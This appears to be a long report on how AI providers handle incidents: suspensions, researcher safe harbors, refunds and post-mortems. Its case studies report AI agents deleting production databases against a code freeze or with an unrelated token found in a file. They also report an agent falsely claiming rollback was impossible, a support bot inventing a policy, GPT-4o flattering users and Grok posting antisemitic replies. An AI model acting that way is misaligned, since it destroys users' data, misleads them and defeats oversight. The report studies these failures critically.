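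Kumma is a talking teddy bear made by the Singapore company FoloToy. In November 2025, the US consumer advocacy group PIRG reported that the bear had explained how to light matches and discussed sexual topics in depth in conversations lasting more than ten minutes. OpenAI told PIRG that it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, confirmed this to NPR in a story carried by Michigan Public (2025).

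FoloToy at first promised to withdraw only Kumma. Around the time of the suspension, it stopped selling all its products and announced a safety audit, Futurism reported. The suspension, the bad press or both may have pushed the company to go further. FoloToy put the toys back on sale after about a week of review. PIRG said the company had made changes to the bear (The National, 2025).

It is unclear whether the suspension lasted. In late November, Landymore found in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that FoloToy's website let customers choose GPT-5.1, then OpenAI's newest model, to run the bear. Despite the headline, neither company had confirmed that OpenAI had lifted the suspension. AFP found a statement on FoloToy's website that Kumma now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Both reports could be accurate,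 since customers could choose between several models.

In 2026, PIRG published a further report, which Landymore covered in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*. FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1, but OpenAI said that FoloToy's access was still revoked. PIRG suggested that FoloToy might be making a false claim about its product. Landymore suggested that the company might instead have opened a new account under another name or be using one of OpenAI's freely downloadable models. A website menu is weak evidence of which model answers a child, and even weaker evidence of what OpenAI decided.

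To test how easily a banned company could return, PIRG also signed up for developer access at five providers. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then built a chatbot that simulated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each. The test shows that FoloToy could have evaded its suspension with little effort, though not that it did. OpenAI replied that it also runs classifiers to protect minors, which might catch a bad toy even if the account is under a different name.

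The suspension could fix only part of the problem. The bear gave some of its dangerous advice, including where to find knives and pills, while running a model from another company, Mistral, which OpenAI did not control. OpenAI also kept supplying several other toymakers and held them responsible for keeping children safe, so a toymaker with weak safeguards and a model meant for adults could repeat the failure. According to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, PIRG urged toymakers to disclose which models they use and to let outside researchers test toys before they go on sale.

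PIRG's researchers ran no obvious risk of losing access, because they had talked to a toy and the account belonged to FoloToy. Southen and Boucher needed accounts with the company they were criticizing, so the company could respond by closing their accounts.

### Suspensions by mistake

On June 5, 2026, OpenAI began investigating reports that some users couldn't access their accounts. About two hours later it wrote that "an issue" had caused it to suspend some accounts incorrectly, but it didn't describe the issue. Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026), a copy of the company's status updates, shows that OpenAI was also sorting out the effects on subscriptions and credits. According to Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), the incident lasted 2 hours and 42 minutes, and OpenAI emailed the affected users once it had restored their access.

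Anyone who had recently posted an embarrassing ChatGPT answer and was locked out that morning could easily have concluded that OpenAI was punishing them, because the timing would have looked as suspicious as it did for Southen. OpenAI's public updates corrected that impression within hours, mainly because the error had affected enough people at once to need a public explanation.

A mistake that affects one person is harder to recognize. On November 28, 2026, a developer named Noah posted a screenshot of his disabled Google account, and millions of people saw it. He said Antigravity, Google's AI coding app, had required an identity check before he could use its models, and that Google had banned the account while he was trying to complete the check. Google's terms allow the company to suspend people from Antigravity for certain uses, such as connecting the app to outside coding tools. Many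 developers therefore took the post as proof that they could also lose their email and photos by using Google's AI.

Google restored the account within a day. Sharma (2026) reports in *A Google account ban just went viral* that Google called the suspension "a mistake on our part" and said it was unrelated to Noah's use of AI. Google blamed automated systems that look for signs of hijacked accounts. It said that people who misuse its AI services normally get a warning and then lose access only to that service. It also promised to let more users recover their accounts by text message.

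Google's explanation is plausible. Noah said that an identity check on a secondary account went unfinished, and a system looking for hijackers might flag that. The explanation also fits his story better than it may seem, because an AI app could have prompted the check even if his use of AI had nothing to do with the ban. But outsiders have only Google's word for what its system detected.

A second complaint made the story more confusing. Another developer, Ed Andersen, said paying for fried chicken with his phone had frozen his Google payments account, which cut off his income from advertising and YouTube. He did not say he had lost his whole account. As Sharma notes, that distinction disappeared as the post spread, and by the time Elon Musk joined in, the discussion was about people whose accounts Google had "randomly" suspended.

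Noah also had help that most people don't get, since Logan Kilpatrick, a Google DeepMind employee, publicly promised a fix. Someone whose post attracts no attention has only the appeal form, and the public may never learn whether it works. Google's quick correction is therefore poor evidence of how it treats ordinary mistakes.

### Working out why an account disappeared

A lockout soon after a critical post is consistent with retaliation, with ordinary enforcement, and with an error. Other evidence can sometimes separate them.

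| Possible reason | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The user exposed a failure | People who made similar outputs without criticizing the company kept their accounts |
| The user misused the product | The notice names a rule that existed at the time, and the provider also enforces it against people nobody has heard of |
| The deployer's product failed | The provider confirms the suspension and says what the deployer has to change |
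| The provider made a mistake | The provider restores the account, along with others that drew no attention |

By this standard, the rifle case is the clearest, because OpenAI named the violation and the video showed it. In the film-still case, an explicit clause appeared only after the first ban, and Southen's claim about other users is some evidence of retaliation, but not strong. Boucher never received a reason.

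Restoring an account doesn't by itself show that the suspension was a mistake, because a provider that had suspended a critic deliberately might also back down after an outcry and call it an error. The June incident looks more like a mistake because OpenAI reversed a whole batch of suspensions. Google's reversal for Noah would be stronger evidence of a mistake if the company had also published how many other accounts the same check had wrongly disabled.

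A company may also have more than one reason for suspending an account. Midjourney could have enforced a real rule against Boucher, but done so sooner because he had embarrassed the company. Even its internal records might not show the second reason if the employee who closed the account noted only which rule Boucher had broken.

### Safe harbors for researchers

Most of what we know about suspended researchers comes from people who were willing to talk. In a 2024 paper, Longpre and colleagues wrote that they knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research, and that Midjourney did so most often. They withheld most of the details to protect the people involved. The one detailed example is the case of Southen, who is among the paper's 23 authors, so the paper doesn't independently confirm his story. The evidence comes from informal discussions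 among the authors and their colleagues, who had all chosen to do this work, so it can show that such suspensions happened but not how common they were.

The sample also leaves out people who were too worried to start. Longpre and colleagues describe how the fear of losing an account affects research. Many researchers wait to see what happens to the first person who tries something. Some may choose milder attacks over the ones that matter most, or share their findings only with friends. Work also concentrates on models that researchers can download and run themselves, such as Meta's Llama, because nobody can lock them out. If these patterns are typical, the companies that suspend most readily will tend to have fewer published flaws, and may look safer as a result.

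Researchers can also lose hundreds of dollars through repeated suspensions without refunds, and a provider may block their credit card and email address. Losing an account may matter less to people who intend harm than to a researcher whose next year of work depends on it. The threat of suspension could then discourage researchers from studying the weaknesses that abusers are using.

Longpre and colleagues propose a remedy with two parts. One is a legal safe harbor, in which a company promises not to sue people for good-faith research that follows its published rules. In the United States, a company might otherwise sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorized access to computers, or under a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act on bypassing technical protections. Researchers had reason to worry about this, because OpenAI had recently responded to a copyright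 suit from the New York Times by arguing that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking. A safe harbor would treat the research it covers as authorized and waive any terms of use that forbid it. It could not protect anyone from criminal charges, which matters for image generators because some images are illegal to make for any purpose.

A technical safe harbor protects researchers' accounts. The company promises to make reasonable efforts not to penalize good-faith researchers, to offer a transparent appeal, and to reinstate anyone it suspended wrongly. It could approve researchers in advance through universities or nonprofits, which would be responsible for any misuse of the access they granted, or it could apply its normal rules and review suspensions afterward.

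In return, researchers would have to report flaws promptly, avoid harming users or exposing private data, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

Longpre and colleagues argue that abusers could not gain protection just by claiming to be researchers, because protection would depend on what people did. Someone who had reported nothing, broken the law or harmed users could not justify their actions afterward, so companies could still suspend them.

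This reply is persuasive for lawsuits, because a court considers the evidence after the event anyway, but it is weaker for accounts. A provider has to decide whether to stop someone while the prompts are still coming in, when Figueroa may look just like an attacker. The provider loses little by waiting if the worst result is another nude picture from the words "beach party", but a review a month later can't take back answers that could help someone build a weapon. A technical safe harbor is therefore much easier to defend for some failures than for others, and a company could reasonably require advance approval for research on the most dangerous ones.

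Advance approval, however, favors people with institutions behind them. Southen, a film artist, and Boucher, who worked independently, would probably have depended on the appeal.

Existing safe harbors were narrow when Longpre and colleagues wrote in March 2024. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta had programs that protected or rewarded people who reported security flaws, but the protection mostly covered traditional problems such as unauthorized access to accounts. It generally did not cover jailbreaks or getting a model to produce abusive content. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so they could withdraw protection when a finding embarrassed them. OpenAI widened its safe harbor to include research on model safety after seeing a draft of the paper, though Longpre and colleagues still found its limits unclear. They found evidence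 of an appeals process at only three of the seven companies they examined: OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

The proposal might not have protected the two people whose bans are best known. Southen posted his images at once instead of reporting them and waiting, and Boucher went to the press. The researchers who found the repeat-a-word attack gave OpenAI 90 days, so they would have had a much stronger claim. But Boucher said the only private contact he could find at Midjourney was a billing address. A safe harbor also needs a working system for reporting flaws, because a company can't fairly require confidential reports if nobody is there to receive them.

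## Refunds and credits

A refund compensates a customer but doesn't change the model, so the same failure can still happen to other customers. The provider may also repair the product, and may announce both in the same post, but it could issue a refund without a repair or make a repair without a refund.

Some forms of compensation are worth much more than others. A subscription refund returns what the customer paid, which is often far less than they lost. Usage credits and reset limits let the customer use more of the product, which costs the provider only the computing and is worthless to someone who has decided to leave. Restoring lost data can be worth more than any refund, but it is possible only if somebody kept a copy. Courts and tribunals normally base damages on the customer's loss, not the product's price. A provider may also pay nothing, as when Midjourney kept the subscription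 fees of the film artist it banned.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a platform for making and running software. After about nine days, the agent deleted the app's database of business executives, even though Lemkin had declared a code freeze (an instruction to change nothing). It also told him that Replit's rollback feature could not restore the data.

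On July 18, Lemkin wrote, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," in a post that LatestLY reproduced. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data himself, while *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes an interview with Replit's chief executive that credits the company. Both could be true if he used Replit's own tool. Either way, the data was recovered, so the refund that followed did not have to make up for its loss.

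On July 20, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion "unacceptable" and said he had contacted Lemkin on Friday morning, as soon as he saw the complaint. "We'll refund him for the trouble," he wrote, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. He also promised a post-mortem, but did not say how much the refund would be.

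Masad also announced an engineering change that probably mattered more than the money. Replit had begun to separate each app's development database, which programmers use for testing, from the production database, which holds the live data. An agent working on the development database should then be unable to touch the live data, whatever commands it issues. According to NDTV, Replit was also developing a chat-only mode, in which users could plan changes without giving the agent access to their code. Database separation protects every customer who has it, including those whose complaints get no publicity. However, the agent could still wreck the development database, and neither change makes it better at obeying a freeze.

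In his post, Masad offered Lemkin a refund but nothing to other customers whose data the agent might have deleted. It's unclear whether there were any such customers.

A complaint about Cursor, an AI code editor from a different company, suggests how a similar loss may be handled when it gets little attention. In *Claude Code Assassin ==> Cursor Support Hides*, posted on Cursor's user forum, Bowen wrote that between July 5 and 9, 2025, the agent had erased a feature he was building, including a database table, without asking him. He wanted his usage fees refunded and a free year on a more expensive plan. A few replies were sympathetic and several suggested that he was at fault. He said Cursor's support staff had not responded.

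Bowen's case is hard to compare with Lemkin's because the companies differ, only Bowen's account of his case is available, and he recovered much of his code from Cursor's saved history. Cursor might also have had a good reason to refuse him, such as a setting that allowed deletions, although he denied turning one on.

### Cursor's invented login policy

Three months earlier, in April 2025, Cursor began logging some users out when they switched between computers. Those who emailed support got a reply from "Sam", an AI bot, saying that this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy that did not exist. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the story spread quickly among developers and that some said they were canceling their subscriptions.

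Michael Truell, a cofounder of Cursor's maker, Anysphere, apologized on Reddit and wrote, "We have no such policy." In a later post on Hacker News, he said that the developer who raised the issue had received a refund and that AI-written support emails were now labeled. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* reproduces The Register's account of both statements.

Cursor had to deal with both the logouts and the invented policy. The logouts apparently came from a race condition, a bug in which the outcome depends on which of two operations finishes first. On slow connections, it created unwanted extra sessions. Cursor fixed the bug. The label did much less about the invented policy, since a labeled bot can make up a rule as easily as an unlabeled one. It does give customers a reason to be skeptical, which would have helped here because many of them believed a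 person had written the message.

Truell mentioned only one refund, to the person whose post had started the discussion. Other customers had the same logouts and false explanation, and some of those who canceled may have done so because of a rule that never existed. Each probably lost very little, perhaps part of a month's fee. But if Anysphere thought the trouble deserved a refund, it's hard to see why only the first person to publicize it should get one.

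### The "HERMES.md" charges

The April 2026 case involving Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is the clearest example of a company changing its answer after a complaint spread. Subscribers pay a flat monthly price for a certain amount of use and can buy more. Anthropic does not let customers run other companies' agents on the flat price, so it tries to detect those agents.

Customers discovered that Claude Code could bill them for extra usage, even when they had monthly allowance left, if their project's change history contained the text "HERMES.md". The software had apparently copied part of that history into the system prompt, and a detector wrongly flagged the file name as a sign that the customer was running Hermes, an outside agent.

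One customer reported a loss of about $200. Anthropic's support service acknowledged a technical error but said it was "unable to issue compensation for degraded service or technical errors" that misrouted charges. The complaint then reached the front page of Hacker News. Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team who posts there as trq_, announced that everyone affected would get a full refund, plus usage credits equal to a month's subscription. He said the team had been working on the problem since the bug surfaced, and that the support process "wasn't set up to route a complex bug like this to engineering".

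Many readers concluded that Anthropic pays only when it gets bad publicity. The sequence of events fits both that view and Thariq's explanation. If support had no way to pass the bug on, the engineers may first have heard of it from the public complaint, and may have offered refunds as soon as they understood it. Either way, the result for customers is much the same, because Anthropic refused a refund when the bug was reported privately and gave one after it was reported publicly.

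Of the companies in these cases, Anthropic went furthest in paying people without an audience. Thariq's promise covered everyone who had hit the bug, and the company was still emailing them when he wrote. But the promise didn't extend to other billing faults. In replies to trq_, one person described an unexplained $45.08 invoice from March and a "brick wall" at support. Another described a $200 charge for a gift subscription sent to an address that didn't work. This person said the support bot had agreed that the charge was unauthorized and promised a follow-up, which never came. Nobody has verified these stories, but cases like these would show whether Anthropic had repaired its support process or only made an exception for one famous bug.

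Thariq's comment described the compensation in more detail than the repair. Removing "HERMES.md" from the detector would fix that case, but the detector could still move customers to more expensive billing without asking them, based on a guess from a few words. One reader suggested returning an error instead, so a wrong guess would interrupt someone's work but not cost them money. Others asked for a post-mortem, as Anthropic has published after drops in model quality.

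In July 2026, a developer in South Korea received a bill from Anthropic for $16.6 million. *Anthropic's Terrifying Billing Glitch Charged A Software Developer $16.6 Million* (Sohail, 2026) noted that the developer's account page showed a balance of $0.00. Less than a week later, Anthropic said that its billing system had malfunctioned and that it had never taken the money, so there was nothing to refund, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *后续：Anthropic 回应 1662 万美元 AI 天价账单，计费系统 Bug 导致* (2026).

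That same month, a lighting designer who used OpenAI's coding agent saw a balance of 491.8 credits drop to zero within one second. The customer bought 1,000 more for $48.40, but they never appeared. The customer was still disputing the loss almost four weeks later in *How OpenAI lost a paying customer over $160 it refuses to explain* (2026), a post on OpenAI's forum. This much more ordinary complaint did not make international news, unlike the bill that nobody could have paid.

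### Who restored PocketOS's data

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage their bookings. On April 24, 2026, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted PocketOS's production database, which was on servers run by the hosting company Railway. Anysphere made Cursor and deployed Anthropic's model in it, but two news reports wrongly attributed Cursor to other companies. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, wrote that Anthropic operates Cursor, and Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, called it "Railway's AI code editor".

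PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post that got more than 6.8 million views. He wrote that the agent was working in a test environment when it hit a problem with its login credentials. It searched for another way in and found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it could do anything in the account. The agent used it to delete a storage volume, and Railway's system carried out the command without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and erased both the live data and the backups on the same volume.

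Crane then asked the agent why it had done this, and it listed the rules it had broken. He calls the list a confession. It is weak evidence of the cause, much weaker than the command and the token, because a model can write a plausible confession whether or not it gives the real reason for its behavior.

Crane first restored a three-month-old backup. He spent Saturday helping rental businesses reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails as customers arrived to collect cars. On Sunday he heard from Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, and Railway recovered the missing data within 30 minutes. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that the recovery was apparently complete.

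Neither Cursor nor Anthropic restored anything. The data came from off-site "disaster backups" that Railway keeps in case a data center fails.

The 30 minutes began when Cooper and Crane got in touch, more than a day after the deletion. Crane says he had alerted Cooper on X within ten minutes, and that Cooper replied, "That 1000% shouldn't be possible." So it's fair to ask whether Railway would have found the backups for a customer whose post nobody had shared. The delay may also have been innocent. Abdelwahab says in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, which may have misled the staff who checked first.

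Railway's website already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours so that customers could restore them, but an older route for software commands skipped that delay. Railway added the delay there and to the deletion of backups. It also promised to make clearer what each access token allows. Railway said that narrower tokens existed, but that the process for creating a token made it easy to end up with more access than the job needed. An agent can still take a business offline by deleting its database, but the owner now has two days to undo the deletion.

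That protection covers all of Railway's customers, including those who never complained, but not people who use Cursor with another hosting company. The agent may also still look for credentials in files it has no reason to open. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion. Crane argued that instructions to a model can't be the only safeguard, and that the systems receiving its commands have to enforce limits. If he is right, Railway was the best place for the fix, but every other host has to make its own.

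Railway's post does not mention compensation. Recovering the database did not make up for what the rental businesses lost that Saturday, and refunding Crane's hosting or Cursor fees would have covered little of that loss.

### When the provider repays only the people who complain

If a fault costs 1,000 customers $200 each and the provider repays only the ten who complain publicly, it pays $2,000 against $200,000 of losses. Its incentive to fix the cause is therefore 1% of the harm.

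Suppose the same failure will recur next year unless the provider spends $20,000 on a repair, which would save customers $200,000. If the provider weighs the repair only against the cost of refunds, it spends less by leaving the fault in place and refunding the next ten customers who complain.

A provider may have even less incentive to correct a billing error than to compensate a customer for data its agent destroyed, because it gains nothing from the lost data but keeps any overcharge it doesn't refund. If it overcharges 1,000 people by $200 each and repays ten of them, it keeps $198,000, before any legal or reputational costs. This is a good reason to treat refusals to refund a known overcharge more seriously than refusals to compensate for a bad answer.

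Several things can raise the provider's cost. The figures in this table are invented too.

| What happens | Expected cost to the provider | Share of the $200,000 loss |
|---|---|---|
| It repays the ten who complain | $2,000 | 1% |
| It repays those ten, and 100 customers worth $300 each leave | $32,000 | 16% |
| It repays everyone, but only if the story goes viral, a one-in-ten chance | $20,000 | 10% |
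| It always repays everyone | $200,000 | 100% |

Once 100 customers leave over a fault, the lost business alone costs the provider more than the $20,000 repair, which can reverse a decision not to fix it. Some will leave without complaining publicly. Melanie Warrick, a startup founder, told Fortune that she gave up on Cursor after an error that never cleared and several identical replies from support. The provider has to work out why customers left, and someone who cancels after a bad month may not explain.

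Concern for reputation probably explains more of how companies responded in the real cases. Replit changed how its customers' apps store data after promising to refund one man, and Railway changed its deletion system without announcing any refund. The cost of a single refund can't explain that much engineering work. Both companies sell to people who need to trust them with live data, and a story about a deleted database could drive away far more customers than the deletion harmed. The 1% figure is therefore a poor predictor of what a provider will do after a story goes viral.

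It may be a better prediction for faults that stay obscure, since bad publicity can't hurt a company over a fault nobody has heard about. Even a promise to repay everyone doesn't fully solve this, because if the provider makes it only when a complaint spreads, as in the third scenario, most faults will still cost it nothing. To bear the whole loss, the provider would have to search its records for affected customers and pay them without waiting for a complaint. That is fairly easy for a billing error, where the records show who paid too much, but much harder for a deleted file or bad advice.

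### Air Canada and compensation by right

Customers can also seek compensation through courts and tribunals, even if few people have seen their complaint online. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy and rejected his claim.

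In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, which tribunal member Christopher Rivers called "a remarkable submission", according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). Moffatt had to show what the chatbot had told him, that he had reasonably relied on it and that doing so had cost him money. The case became famous because of the ruling, so publicity can't explain why he won.

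The same reasoning would make Anysphere responsible for Sam's login policy if a customer had lost money by believing it. But Moffatt's claim was unusually simple, because the chatbot had made a specific promise and the loss was the difference between two fares. If an agent deletes a business's database, the business's contract may limit the damages it can recover. The British Columbia tribunal's decisions also don't bind other courts.

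Like refunds, damages don't repair the chatbot, and they affect the provider's incentive only if people claim them. Few customers will go to a tribunal over $200. If 50 of the 1,000 customers in the example did so and won, the provider would pay $10,000, or 5% of the loss, before legal costs. That is five times what it paid when it compensated only the people who complained in public, but still not enough to justify the $20,000 repair.

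A class action could bring the figure much closer to the full loss, if the customers can show that the company owed them something. Claude subscribers have sued Anthropic in a federal court in California, alleging that it misled them about how much use they would get from its most expensive plans. Anthropic has asked the judge to dismiss the case. It argues that the subscribers are ignoring the actual wording of its promises, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*. Moffatt did not have that difficulty, because the chatbot had told him exactly what he could claim and by when.

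## What published explanations reveal about incident handling

Unless a court orders a company to hand over its internal records, outsiders mostly depend on the company's post-mortem, a published account of what went wrong, when it happened and what the company did about it. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic all publicly explained major failures. Their accounts describe test results, code changes and decisions that outside testers could not have discovered, but each company chose what to include.

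### The stages of an incident

An incident starts with detection, when someone at the provider learns that something may be wrong with the product, perhaps from an automated monitor, a colleague or an angry post. In triage, staff decide whether the report is real, how serious it is and who should deal with it. Containment limits the harm, often before anyone knows the cause, for example with a rollback or a prompt block. Engineers then look for the cause, build a remedy and check that it works. Disclosure means telling users and anyone else the failure affected.

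| Stage | What a post-mortem can show | What readers have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | When public complaints began, which others can confirm | When staff first noticed, and whether anyone had warned them |
| Triage | Usually very little | How seriously staff took the reports, and who decided what to do |
| Containment | When the bad behavior stopped | How many people it reached first |
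| Finding the cause | A mechanism that fits the symptoms | Whether anything else contributed |
| Remedy | Changes that users can see in the product | Changes to internal rules and reviews |
| Checking the remedy | Test results, if the company publishes them | Whether the tests would have caught the original failure |
| Disclosure | The date and the text | What the company left out |

A company's explanation of an incident is more believable when it includes something the company had a reason to hide, such as a warning that staff ignored, or when someone with different interests confirms part of it. Precise times can make an explanation look more informative than it is. In its notices about mistaken suspensions in June 2026, for example, OpenAI gave exact times but described the cause only as "an issue".

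### OpenAI's two accounts of the flattery

OpenAI twice explained the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the updated ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them.

OpenAI published its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29. The company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to change its training, expand user testing before release and offer a choice of personalities. It did not mention whether anyone had noticed the problem before launch. Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, called the post "relatively thin". Three days after that first post, OpenAI published a much longer one, which Willison compared to a good post-mortem of an outage.

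In the second account, OpenAI partly blamed the new reward based on users' ratings. The effect of such a reward depends on its weight. Suppose there are only two reward signals, one for overall quality and one for ratings. An honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for ratings, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings count a quarter as much as quality, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.925 to 0.825. If they count 0.6 times as much, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.14 to 1.10, and training starts to favor flattery even though the quality signal hasn't changed.

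These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real weights. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI thought they might all have contributed to the failure.

The pre-release evidence was mixed. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test (a comparison of two versions on live users) seemed to like it. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for a while and had researchers working on related issues. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later wrote that releasing it was "the wrong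 call".

The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because OpenAI judged it partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to training. If people tend to reward flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and the test. A larger test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. The expert testers were not relying on those ratings.

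OpenAI's account of the testers' doubts is probably true, because the company had little reason to invent doubts that make its decision look worse. But readers don't know how many testers objected, how strongly, or who overruled them.

OpenAI began the rollback on Monday, April 28, four days after it had started releasing the update. It also promised that problems such as deception, hallucination and personality could now block a launch, even if A/B results were good and the only evidence of a problem was a tester's judgment. OpenAI planned to add sycophancy tests, try an opt-in "alpha" phase for some updates, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. The promise to block bad launches is harder for outsiders to check than the promise of better release notes, because a launch that never happens usually leaves no public trace.

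When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies in targeted tests had dropped from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6%. In a sample of real conversations, it measured a fall of 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The comparison was with the most recent GPT-4o, not the April 25 version, so GPT-4o was still sycophantic in about one in seven targeted tests more than three months after the rollback. The rollback had removed an unusually bad form of sycophancy, but the earlier model was sycophantic too.

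OpenAI made these measurements itself, and the targeted prompts were presumably chosen to provoke flattery, so 14.5% is not the rate in ordinary use. Concern also continued after the rollback. In July 2025, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* responded to a New York Times article about people whose conversations with ChatGPT had sent them "spiraling", and identified areas that might need more oversight.

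### Grok's two failures in 2025

On May 14, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began answering unrelated questions on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. The next day, xAI said someone had changed the bot's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time to make it give a specific response on a political topic. The company said the change was unauthorized, violated its policies and bypassed its normal review, but did not say who had made it.

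xAI promised three things. It would publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to respond at any hour to bad answers that its automated systems missed. It had reason to tighten its controls, because in February an xAI executive had already blamed an employee for an unapproved instruction. That one told Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

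On July 8, less than two months after the May incident, Grok praised Hitler in replies on X, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks about people's surnames. xAI deleted posts and switched off the bot's replies that afternoon. On July 12, xAI published an explanation that blamed a software update from about 11 p.m. on July 7, which had added old, discarded instructions to the ones the bot was using. The old instructions were active for about 16 hours.

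xAI removed Grok's instructions one at a time, observed how the answers changed, and identified three that mattered. One told Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering. The third told it to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging.

None of these three instructions would do much harm under a post about football. But Grok also read the surrounding thread, so when a thread was full of antisemitic jokes, following the instruction to match its tone meant adding another. The other two instructions gave Grok a reason to join in and removed a reason to hold back. Once it had posted a hateful reply, that reply became part of the thread it was supposed to match, and users could ask it to elaborate.

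Critics had already suggested a different cause, a line that xAI had added to the published system prompt a few days earlier. It told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and xAI deleted it on July 8. xAI's July 12 account focused on the old instructions, and outsiders can't tell how much the newer line contributed. xAI also said that the cause was independent of the underlying model. That is true of what changed on July 7, but if a few sentences about tone could lead the model to praise Hitler, its training against doing so was presumably weak.

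The controls that xAI promised in May would not have prevented this. Requiring review of prompt edits may not help when a change elsewhere in the code brings back old text. Publishing the current prompt doesn't help much if the live bot also follows instructions missing from the published file, though publication did let critics find the line about politically incorrect claims. The monitoring team should have been useful whatever the cause. xAI says it noticed the bad replies on the morning of July 8, yet the bot kept posting until mid-afternoon. The company didn't explain whether the team was slow, lacked the authority to switch off the bot or wasn't fully in place.

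The May remedy dealt with who could edit the prompt. But both incidents were possible partly because new instructions could go live on X before anyone had tested what Grok would write under them. Running the bot on a few hundred real threads, including hostile ones, would probably have exposed the July problem before launch. xAI's new review may still have stopped other unauthorized edits, which nobody outside the company would have heard about.

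### Anthropic's three bugs in 2025

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began reporting worse answers. Anthropic had trouble telling these reports from the ordinary variation in feedback, and began investigating only when they became more frequent and persistent toward the end of the month. If a provider normally gets about 1,000 complaints a day, give or take 100, a bug that adds 50 a day could go unnoticed for weeks.

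According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, Anthropic found three faults: its systems had sent some requests to the wrong servers, produced odd characters or broken code in some answers, and selected lower-quality responses more often than they should have. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the faults affected 16% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour.

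*Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) reproduces a notice in which Anthropic said that one bug had affected a small percentage of Sonnet 4 requests from August 5 and had grown worse from August 29, and that a second bug began on August 26. Complaints had followed much the same course, which they probably wouldn't have done if users had only been imagining the decline.

That notice, from around September 9, described both bugs as resolved. But a September 12 entry on Anthropic's status page for the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), added that the second bug had also affected another model, Opus 3. The company announced only then that it had identified the root causes and put mitigations in place for each. The post-mortem, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), published on September 17, dates the end of the server fix's rollout on Anthropic's own platform to September 16, about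 a week after the notice described the bugs as resolved.

Many users had suspected that Anthropic was deliberately serving a weaker model to save computing power. The company replied that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The post-mortem convincingly attributes the complaints to bugs, with mechanisms and dates that fit them. But it can't prove that Anthropic never lowers quality for those reasons, which would require the company's full records of what it served and why. Willison welcomed the detail and noted that the company's reputation for reliability had "taken a notable hit". A company in that position has equally strong motives to explain the failure thoroughly and to present it as accidental.

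### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic had to explain another decline, this time in its coding agent, Claude Code. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported users' complaints on April 14. On April 23, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which attributed the decline to three unrelated changes to the product and not to the underlying models, which had not changed.

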